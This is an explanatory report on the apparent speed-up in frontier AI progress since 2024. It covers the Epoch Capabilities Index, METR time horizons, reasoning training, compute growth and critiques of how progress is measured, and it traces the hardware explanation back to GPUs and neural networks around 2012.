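# Why AI progress has sped up: compute scale, robotics and the competing explanations

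## What has sped up, and what would count as a cause

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or writing a program. The best AI systems have improved for more than a decade, and since 2024 they have improved faster. The most common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each AI model from nearly 40 standard tests, called benchmarks, as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. The top score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. In late 2025, the models of one company, Anthropic, began improving faster again. METR, an independent research organisation that studies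 AI risk, investigated why in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Almost all frontier models are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by adjustable connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of such a model into stages, two of which matter most here. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. It makes a guess, and a program compares the guess with the real data and adjusts the connections slightly so that the next guess comes closer. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses.

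Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward instead of by imitating examples. For example, developers give the model a maths problem with a checkable answer and let it write out its steps. If the answer is right, they adjust the model so that it produces similar steps more often. A reasoning model is a language model that has had a great deal of this training and writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch AI counts OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, as the first.

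All of this takes calculation, or compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is used to produce a model, and inference compute is used to run it when it answers a question or does a task. Reasoning models use more of both because they need extra training to reason well and then write much more text for each answer.

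A method is parallel if most of its calculations can happen at the same time on many processors. Neural networks suit this because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and a processor can calculate one entry of the result without waiting for the others. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that do many such calculations at once. Bengio and colleagues report that a pretraining run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Reasoning is a partial exception because a model writes its steps one after another. This makes a single long answer hard to split up, although thousands of attempts at different problems can run at the same time.

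Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers multiply training compute by this gain in efficiency to get effective compute. If a new method needs a third as much compute, a training run using it is equivalent to one three times as large using the old method. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, this idea has two limitations. Measured efficiency gains include the effect of better data, so "algorithmic" is a loose name for them. The definition also breaks down for distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model appears very efficient, but distillation doesn't produce a model better than the large one.

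### Progress and acceleration are different things to explain

Someone who asks why AI is moving so fast may want to know why it improves at all, why it improves at its usual rate, or why that rate went up. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. For instance, the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* sets out the view that AI progress comes largely from companies buying more and more chips. That may well explain why AI improves and why it does so at its usual rate, but it doesn't explain why the rate went up. If companies quadruple their compute every year, and each quadrupling adds the same number of points to an index, the index rises in a straight line for as long as the quadrupling continues. For the index to rise faster, compute has to grow faster, each quadrupling has to add more points than it used to, or something else has to contribute.

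Acceleration means a rise in the rate of progress, and a trend break is a date at which the slope of a fitted trend changes. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR was confident that the speed-up at Anthropic was not caused by an acceleration in the scaling of training compute. That finding is consistent with Anthropic's compute growing enormously every year, as long as it grew at about the same rate as before.

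One way to measure acceleration is to count how many years of progress at the usual rate happen in a single year. An earlier pilot survey, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute, which most naturally means three years' growth in one year.

A one-time jump can look like an acceleration. Suppose a company trains one model on far more chips than usual and then returns to its usual practice. The trend line steps up once and continues at its old slope, but with only two or three new models, nobody can tell the step from a steeper line. To address this, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves to the early data and compares how well each predicts later models. One is a single straight line, another is a pair of lines that may differ in both height and slope,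 and the most extreme is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Even a curve that fits well may mislead about timing, because a real acceleration might come on gradually and have no single date, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes.

### Five ways for the rate to rise

Progress can speed up because an input starts growing faster. If spending on chips used to triple every year and now grows sixfold every year, progress should quicken even if the chips themselves don't improve. This is the easiest of the five possible causes to check where the companies' figures are public.

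Progress can speed up when a new input appears. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, RL took up a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now takes up the majority. As a made-up illustration, if total training compute grows fourfold a year while RL's share rises from 1% to 50% in two years, RL compute grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. After that, it can grow little faster than the total. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, suggests the present speed-up may be temporary because laboratories are ramping up expensive methods from very low baselines.

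A steady input can also produce a sudden gain if it improves models enough for a previously useless training method to start working. RL rewards a model for right answers, so a model that never reaches one has nothing to learn from. 80,000 Hours offers this as the reason RL for reasoning seemed not to work before 2023, when each step was too unreliable and the chains of reasoning went wrong. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in 27,000 tries. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight.

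Another route is feedback, where progress raises the rate of further progress. AI systems that write code and run experiments can help build better AI systems, which help more. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd describes a similar loop in which more revenue pays for more compute, which keeps the cycle going. Strong feedback makes the rate of progress rise year after year, whereas the other routes may raise it to a new level where it stays. Feedback is weak if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, because the gain from the extra help then shrinks and the speed-up fades.

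The last possibility is that some or all of the apparent acceleration comes from how AI is measured. An index has no natural unit. *General capability* compares the ECI with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130, because the statistical model behind the scale sets the intervals. The result also depends on which tests and models are included. Epoch AI points out that the measures on which it found acceleration lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and companies have focused their training. The acceleration would then be real but narrower than "AI has sped up" suggests. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that Anthropic's public models alone could show a one-time jump with no change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the company's unreleased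 models rule that out.

### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration and does not estimate what happened. Let an index rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute:

index = *k* × log₁₀(training compute × efficiency) + constant

80,000 Hours estimates that training compute grows about 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3x. Together, they increase effective compute about 12x a year (4 × 3), or 1.08 powers of ten. If that yields 8 index points a year, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 7.4 points (8 ÷ 1.08).

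If the index rose by 15 points a year with *k* unchanged, effective compute would have to grow by 15 ÷ 7.4, or about 2.02, powers of ten a year, which is about 106x. Counting years gives the same answer, because 15 points is 1.875 ordinary years of progress and 12 to the power 1.875 is about 106.

So a rate that less than doubles on the index corresponds to a yearly growth factor almost nine times as large. If efficiency kept growing 3x a year, training compute would have to grow about 35x a year instead of 4x. If compute kept growing 4x, efficiency would have to grow about 26x. Both could also speed up, compute to roughly 13x and efficiency to roughly 8x. The index can't distinguish these cases because it reflects only the product of the two growth factors.

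The required factor also depends heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency gains. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10x a year, with very wide uncertainty. Using 10x instead of 3x raises the ordinary growth of effective compute to 40x a year and the growth needed for 15 points to about 1,000x.

The index could also rise faster without faster growth in effective compute. If effective compute keeps growing 12x a year but each tenfold increase becomes worth 13.9 points instead of 7.4, the index rises by 15 points a year. According to the same essay, this could happen because some changes in method save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. A single constant *k* leaves out such cases, and much of the argument about hardware depends on them.

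### The hardware and robotics explanations, and their rivals

A cause of the acceleration is something without which progress would have continued at its earlier rate. It must have changed, or begun to matter, at about the time progress sped up, and it must have applied to the models whose scores rose. Timing does little to separate the possible causes of the 2024 acceleration because, as Epoch AI notes, greater inference compute, heavier use of RL and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within the same few months. The speed-up of late 2025 may have a different cause.

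The hardware explanation holds that computers became large enough for methods that do many calculations at once. In its simple version, the ideas existed long before the machines they needed. 80,000 Hours traces deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to insights of the 1970s and 1980s that took off once researchers had massive data and computing power. This explains long-term progress but not why it sped up. The stronger version adds that some methods become useful only once models are large enough. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that training on human ratings and training for reasoning would plausibly have been a waste of time on a small model such as OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. If so, hardware didn't have to grow any faster in 2024 to cause the speed-up. It only had to reach the scale at which reasoning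 training worked well, and that training then produced the faster progress. A sceptic can accept all this and reply that somebody still had to work out the training. If the speed-up needed both, then removing either would have prevented it, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit into percentages.

The robotics explanation starts from what text leaves out. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that seeing and moving, which people find easy, are harder for machines than abstract reasoning. The AI researcher Yann LeCun claimed in 2022 that no language model would ever learn why an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. 80,000 Hours quotes him as a warning to forecasters, since GPT-3.5 could answer the question with some consistency within months. Embodied AI, which senses and acts through a physical or simulated body, has to deal with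 friction, clutter and accidents that no programmer can list in advance. In the strongest version of the argument, these difficulties forced researchers to replace hand-written rules with systems that learn from raw sensor data and from trial and error, and the resulting methods and data then made AI in general more capable.

Robotics can explain the acceleration only if something from it entered frontier models shortly before progress sped up. Advances in AI also improve robots, which is easy to mistake for robotics improving AI. Bengio and colleagues describe vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, as the centre of recent advances in robotics. When developers build such a model on top of an existing language model, the better robots result from progress in AI and are not evidence that robotics caused it.

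The rival explanations are these:

- Researchers began to find compute-saving algorithms faster than before.
- Companies learned to train models to reason by RL, and would have gained from it without any threshold in hardware.
- Developers replaced raw web text with filtered, machine-generated and purpose-built training data.
- Investors and customers supplied money at a growing rate, and it bought chips and staff.
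- AI systems became useful enough in AI research to speed up the work on their successors.
- The tests, the scale or the selection of models made steady progress look like acceleration.

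## Trend data: when the pace changed and by how much

The case that AI progress sped up in 2024 rests mainly on two series of measurements, the ECI and METR's time horizon. Both use nearly the same equation to condense many test results into one number per model. The equation matters because one serious doubt about the speed-up is that the method, or the choice of tests, made steady progress look like a speed-up.

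### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can't follow progress for long. On a hard one, early models all score near zero, and on an easy one, later models all score near 100%. The ECI gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Gregory Lewis gives the equation in *General capability*:

score of a model on a benchmark = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply it separates models of similar ability. The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

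Epoch AI starts with only the benchmark scores and uses a program to find the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark discriminations that best reproduce them. This method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. But few results overlap. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and the typical model has results on a minority of the benchmarks.

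The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure uses human working time as its unit. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) fits this curve to the results:

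chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The main difference from the ECI is that METR measures or estimates each task's difficulty directly, as a length of time, while Epoch AI infers it from the scores. If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes.

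The two hours in a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

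### How much faster progress became

Epoch AI dates the change in the ECI's pace to April 2024, when it rose by 90% to about 15 points a year. A later Epoch AI analysis groups models by type instead of by date. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and the best non-reasoning models gained 6.

The pace varied around the average of 6. In the scores that accompany the later analysis, GPT-4 has 126.2 points in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo has 127.6 in April 2024, a gain of 1.4 points in thirteen months. GPT-4.5, also a non-reasoning model, reached 137.6 in February 2025, a gain of 10 points in less than eleven months. So non-reasoning models also improved much faster from the spring of 2024 onwards. The small gain in the year before that depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score was near the bottom of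 that range, the earlier gain was much larger and the later speed-up was smaller.

METR reports its trend as a doubling time, the number of days the longest horizon takes to double. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and retested 14 models. The last column below gives the new figures as growth per year.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
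| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The top row mixes old and new results, because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023. It also includes the fast recent years, so it understates how much the pace changed. Even so, the horizon has doubled about 2.2 times as often since 2024 as over the whole series. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth lower, at 10x a year, against 3x before 2024, but that is also about twice as many doublings a year. Epoch AI did its own fit to METR's series and found a much smaller acceleration, of 40% from October 2024.

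The choice of tasks alone affected these figures substantially. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made its time horizon estimates too low for weak models and too high for strong ones, which made the trend steeper. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The doubling times in the table were calculated before this correction.

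The newest models are the hardest to place because they have nearly run out of tasks. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. METR's own checks support his caution:

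- Leaving out the public tasks cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes.
- Marking the model as perfect on every task under 15 minutes, which is better than it did, lowers the estimate from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and pushed the 50% point outwards.

An error of this size matters a lot for a claim about the last few months and much less for one about several years. The difference between 12 hours and 7 hours 11 minutes is about three-quarters of a doubling, or 65 days of progress at the pace since 2024.

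When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Time horizons therefore can't show whether the pace changed again after 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cites a figure of 1.9x for Anthropic's models since October 2025 from METR's November report, but that figure is based on Anthropic's own benchmark index.

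### Testing the acceleration on data the curves had not seen

A trend line that is allowed to bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit is weak evidence that the pace changed. Epoch AI's April 2026 study therefore judged its eight curves by how well they predicted later models.

It ran the test on four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. The third was an index that Epoch AI built from mathematics benchmarks, which range from competition problems to FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code under tight limits.

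The eight curves ranged from slow to explosive growth. The first three were a single straight line, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line that could bend once, at whichever date best fit the data. The other five steepened continuously. In order, they were a line with a slight logarithmic curve, a quadratic curve, a power curve, an exponential curve and a hyperbola.

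For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and predicted what came later. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again at each step, until the end of the series. The main score was the average size of the error over the following six months. To check whether the top-ranked curve depended on a few AI models, Epoch AI repeated the ranking with single observations or blocks of data left out. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between releases so that a company couldn't appear to progress faster just by releasing models more often.

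Other curves fit better than a single straight line on three of the four measures. The best fit across those three was a pair of straight lines, with a one-off jump at the first reasoning models and then a slope two to three times as steep. However, several steepening curves fit about as well on individual measures. Epoch AI therefore found strong evidence of acceleration but couldn't tell whether progress had moved to a new steady pace, as the pair of lines implies, or was still speeding up, as an exponential curve implies. Its later ECI analysis describes the best reasoning models as advancing in a straight line since September 2024, which favours the steady pace for the industry as a whole.

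WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI offers two possible reasons. The first is that a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and companies have not aimed their recent RL training at that kind of work. If so, the acceleration is real but limited to some kinds of work. The second is that the series contains only about one year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration. One short series isn't enough to tell which reason is right.

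The three measures that did accelerate are the ones that lean towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and RL can reward the correct ones. A model that gets better at proofs through this training may get no better at, say, judging which of two business plans is sounder, because no program can check that judgment. Epoch AI wants to add benchmarks from other fields, but few can measure both old and new models, because usually the old ones score near zero or the new ones near 100%.

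### How uncertain the date is

Epoch AI's two dates for the change, April 2024 for the ECI and October 2024 for METR's series, are six months apart. An independent reanalysis of METR's series shows that the data don't fix the date precisely. The analyst removed a fifth of the record-setting models at random, fitted a line with one bend to the rest, and repeated this a few thousand times. The median date was late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but the 5th percentile was the start of 2023.

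The bend could have come much earlier than April 2024, but 95% of the fits put it before mid-May. Epoch AI's October date for the same series is well outside that range, so the fitting method matters as much as the choice of models. The true uncertainty is also larger than these percentiles, because removing models at random doesn't account for errors in the horizons themselves, which METR often puts at a factor of two in either direction.

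Moving the date of the speed-up by a few months can change which explanations look plausible. The first public reasoning models arrived in September, so they could have caused a speed-up that began in October but not one that began in April, five months before their release.

### Whether the measures created the bend

Lewis first objects in *General capability* that equal steps on the ECI scale needn't be equal gains in capability, because the size of the steps depends on the logistic curve assumed in the equation.

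Whether progress appears to speed up can depend on the axis. By Lewis's figures, METR's time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. That gain in minutes was larger than all earlier progress combined, but it was only about 1.3 doublings. Any exponential growth appears to accelerate when plotted in minutes. Epoch AI's finding is stronger evidence of acceleration because it found a bend in the logarithm of the horizon, where steady exponential growth would give a straight line.

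The arbitrary scale probably did not create the 2024 bend in the ECI. Lewis notes that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark scores about as well as the logistic curve. He also finds that the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, and accepts that a different curve would not change the broad picture much.

His more damaging point is that the bend may reflect a change in the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time, and most of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. If such tests came to make up more of the index, the newest models' scores would pull away from the old trend even if their general ability grew steadily. As evidence, Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones.

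Lewis thinks something similar happened to METR's series. The easiest quarter of its tasks are mostly very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. A project requires many steps to go right, which magnifies small differences between models. Steady progress would therefore look faster once models had mastered the short actions and moved on to the projects. The speed-up in METR's scores begins at about that point. If he is right, the ECI and the time horizon don't confirm each other, because at about the same stage both switched to tests that exaggerate differences.

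He calls this far from conclusive. The ECI's equation includes a discrimination term to correct for sharper tests, and the same pattern would appear if AI really sped up and the correction worked. He also didn't recalculate the index with only the older or only the newer benchmarks. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with low discrimination, shows no bend, which fits his account but also fits Epoch AI's explanations. His objection weakens the evidence for the size of the acceleration more than the evidence that something changed. A shift in the tests could have produced some of the 90%, but nobody has yet measured how much.

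### Tests that a program can mark

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes the tasks as unrealistic. He cites differences from real work that METR itself lists: a program can score all of the tasks, none involves dealing with other AI agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar for software that people have to rely on.

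These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of someone's job. METR agrees, and found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. But the objections mainly concern how capable agents are, rather than how fast they are improving. If the horizon for real work were always a tenth of the measured one, it would still double just as often. METR reports that the 80% horizon, although much shorter than the 50% one, follows a very similar trend.

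METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond METR's own tasks. On science questions, mathematics contests and other programming tests, time horizons were 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months, so fast growth was not limited to one set of software tasks. All of these tests have answers that can be marked right or wrong, so the comparison doesn't show how fast AI is improving at work without clear right answers.

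### The comparison with real work

Ramez Naam argues from company data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the rate differs too. Some forecasters estimate horizons beyond METR's ceiling using the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, a rise of 15 points a year would mean three doublings, or eightfold growth. Naam compared such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 on how often AI succeeds at tasks inside the two companies.

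He finds that AI reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The task lengths estimated from the ECI were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

METR would expect part of that gap. Its task lengths reflect how long the work takes people who are new to a project, such as freelancers or recent hires, and Naam notes estimates that experts are up to ten times faster. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of three to four, or about two doublings. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

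Naam says the gap is growing, however, which a fixed discount can't explain. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks rose far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. This is direct evidence against the assumption that benchmark gains carry over at full speed to research work. But it covers only four months at one company, and the tasks may not have stayed equally hard. As models improve, researchers may give them more awkward tasks of the same length, which would hold the success rate down.

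Naam's evidence doesn't show whether progress sped up in 2024. OpenAI's monthly figures begin in January 2026 and Google's cover a single period, so neither includes data from before the change. These figures count much more against forecasts based on the trend than against the 2024 speedup.

### From timing and size to cause

Fits to the ECI and METR's series most often date the change to between spring and autumn 2024. Estimates of its size range from a 40% increase in METR's series to a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models as for non-reasoning models. The timing rules out causes that first appeared in 2025.

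However, the dates are release dates, and a model comes out months after the decisions that made it better. A cause of the 2024 bend may therefore have begun in 2023, and the lag probably differed between companies. Epoch AI's two lines also don't isolate the effect of reasoning training. The fit uses only each model's date, its score and whether it counts as a reasoning model, so the lines would look the same if better data in the same models had caused some of the improvement.

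## The historical record: parallel methods and the hardware they needed

AI progress also sped up around 2012, when neural networks became the leading method. Researchers had worked out how to train them decades earlier, and a common explanation for the delay is that computers had been too slow. This episode is the main precedent for the hardware explanation of 2024.

### Thirty years at one million instructions per second

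The roboticist Moravec (1998) made an early version of the argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, which compared what AI programs could do with the speed of their computers, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). By his count, computers in general became a hundred thousand times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS.

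Moravec attributes this mostly to money. In the 1960s, AI laboratories used machines that cost a few million dollars. Later, grants shrank, and a growing number of research groups bought cheaper machines. A Vax cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, a Sun workstation cost about $10,000 a few years later, and a basic personal computer cost $1,000 in 1990. Each ran at about 1 MIPS, so falling prices gave the field more computers instead of faster ones. After 1990, the computing power available to each program roughly doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

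Moravec matched these speeds to what a vision program could do: track a white line at 1 MIPS, follow a complex patch of grey at 10 MIPS, and follow a road at 100 MIPS. He credits the end of the stall for the robots of the 1990s that drove across country and crawled over Mars. In his account, better robots are a result of faster computers, not a cause of progress in AI.

He also noticed that faster computers favoured programs that learn. The text-reading programs of the late 1980s ran on 10-MIPS machines and relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Programs that large had too many settings for a programmer to adjust well.

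The best evidence that hardware was responsible for the stall comes from computer chess, because computer companies kept lending chess researchers their fastest machines throughout. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer, which needs about 16,000 instructions per position, would have had to run at about 3 million MIPS to match that speed. Chess is an imperfect comparison, though. Its rules are exact and a program can search ahead through the moves, so it may have been an easier problem than vision or translation.

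John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and a founder of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls deciding otherwise in the early 1970s, when his laboratory's computer was far too slow for even simple robot vision in real time. The history of the 1990s doesn't fully settle their disagreement, because the successful programs of that decade used thirty years of new ideas as well as faster machines.

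### From faster computers to parallel ones

Moravec's argument covers any increase in speed. It doesn't explain why neural networks had to wait until about 2012, since ordinary processors had been improving quickly for two decades by then. That takes a narrower argument, which has five premises:

1. Researchers knew the main methods by about 1990.
2. The methods worked well only in networks too large for ordinary processors to train in a reasonable time.
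3. Most of the calculations in a neural network can happen at the same time.
4. Cheap hardware that could do this became available only in the 2000s.
5. When researchers ran the old methods on it, the results improved enough to win over the field.

The methods were old, according to the dates in *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). Backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each connection in a network to reduce its errors, dates from 1963, and researchers reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with the same small detector at every position, date from 1982, and a team trained one by backpropagation in 1989.

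A computer's ordinary processor, the central processing unit (CPU), suited these methods badly. It receives data from memory through a single channel, and large matrix multiplications quickly use up that channel's capacity. By the early 1980s, researchers were already arguing in essays that neural networks needed massive parallelism, and engineers built parallel computers in that decade and the next. But most of those machines suited logic programming better than neural networks, and too few customers bought them to pay for new versions.

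GPUs survived because people wanted them for video games. Chip companies were not responding to progress in neural networks when they improved GPUs in the early 2000s, so AI progress can't explain why the hardware arrived when it did.

### How a matrix multiplication splits up

A unit in a neural network multiplies each input by the strength of its connection and adds up the results. Suppose a layer has two units, each with two inputs, and it processes two images at once. The first matrix below has a row of connection strengths for each unit, and the second has a column of inputs for each image.

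```
[2  1]   [1  4]   [2×1 + 1×5   2×4 + 1×2]   [ 7  10]
[0  3] × [5  2] = [0×1 + 3×5   0×4 + 3×2] = [15   6]
```

The answer consists of four sums that don't depend on each other. A single processor calculates them one at a time, while four processors can finish them all in the time one sum takes. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices involves a million independent sums to divide among processors.

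Some of the work still has to happen in order. A layer can't start until the layer before it has finished, and each training update starts from the network produced by the last one, which limits how far parallel training can go. Calculations within an update can still run in parallel, and larger layers provide more of them.

Using a GPU this way also required new software. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) multiplied two matrices of that size on a graphics card. This took about 20 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent moving numbers on and off the card, so they kept the network on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) explain in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* that before 2007, programmers also had to rewrite every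 calculation as graphics operations. In 2007, Nvidia introduced CUDA, a general programming language for its GPUs.

### Old methods on a graphics card

Raina and colleagues measured how much a GPU sped up the training of deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. They compared an Nvidia GTX 280 graphics card, which has 240 small processing cores, with a dual-core CPU running highly optimised software. The card was 13 times as fast on the smallest network and 73 times as fast on the largest, which had 45 million connections. Training the largest network took 29 minutes per million examples on the card and about 35 hours on the CPU.

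Published networks of this kind had between 1.6 and 3.8 million connections. The team could now train one with 100 million in about a day instead of several weeks. Their experiments measured only running time, not whether the larger networks recognised images better.

Cireşan and colleagues tested that on the same model of card. Their task was MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The best methods for it had become increasingly elaborate. The team went back to a plain network and standard backpropagation, and asked whether such networks failed or just needed more training. The card ran the training calculations 40 times as fast as a CPU. They trained five networks:

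| Hidden layers | Connections (millions) | Training time (hours) | Errors on 10,000 test digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 49 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 46 |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 41 |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 35 |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 44 |

The best network made 35 errors, compared with 39 for the previous record, which a more complex method had set. A difference of four errors could easily be chance, and the other four networks didn't beat the record. The comparison with earlier plain networks is more convincing, because one from 2003, with a single hidden layer of 800 units, made 70 errors. More compute halved that number and made a basic method as accurate as the most sophisticated ones. The best network took nearly five days to train and would have taken about six months at a fortieth of the speed.

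This is the cleanest test of the hardware explanation, because the learning algorithm was decades old. The team did rely on one newer technique. They rotated, stretched and warped every digit before each pass through the training images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Without this, a network with 12 million connections could have memorised the training set. But the warping technique dated from 2003, and a method that the network outperformed had also used it.

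*My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), by Jürgen Schmidhuber, credits the 2010 record mainly to the computing power of the GPU. Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper on that record, so this isn't an independent judgement. His timeline also contains some evidence that hardware wasn't the only cause of progress. In 2009, deep recurrent networks won three competitions in reading connected handwriting, even though they gain less from parallel hardware because they process their input one step at a time.

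Large clusters of CPUs could also provide enough parallel computing. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 ordinary machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. Hooker notes that *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, published a year later, solved the same task with four GPUs and two CPU cores. The biggest change GPUs made was to lower the price. A company like Google could afford the 1,000 machines, but far more laboratories could afford the GPUs.

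### AlexNet and the arrival of large datasets

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a convolutional network, and trained it on two graphics cards (GPUs). It won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs identify objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15%, against about 26% for the runner-up. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), a paper on designing AI hardware and software together, treats AlexNet as the tipping point for deep learning on GPUs. Hooker links the gains on ImageNet in 2011, 2012 and 2015 to increasingly deep networks, which GPUs had made it possible to train.

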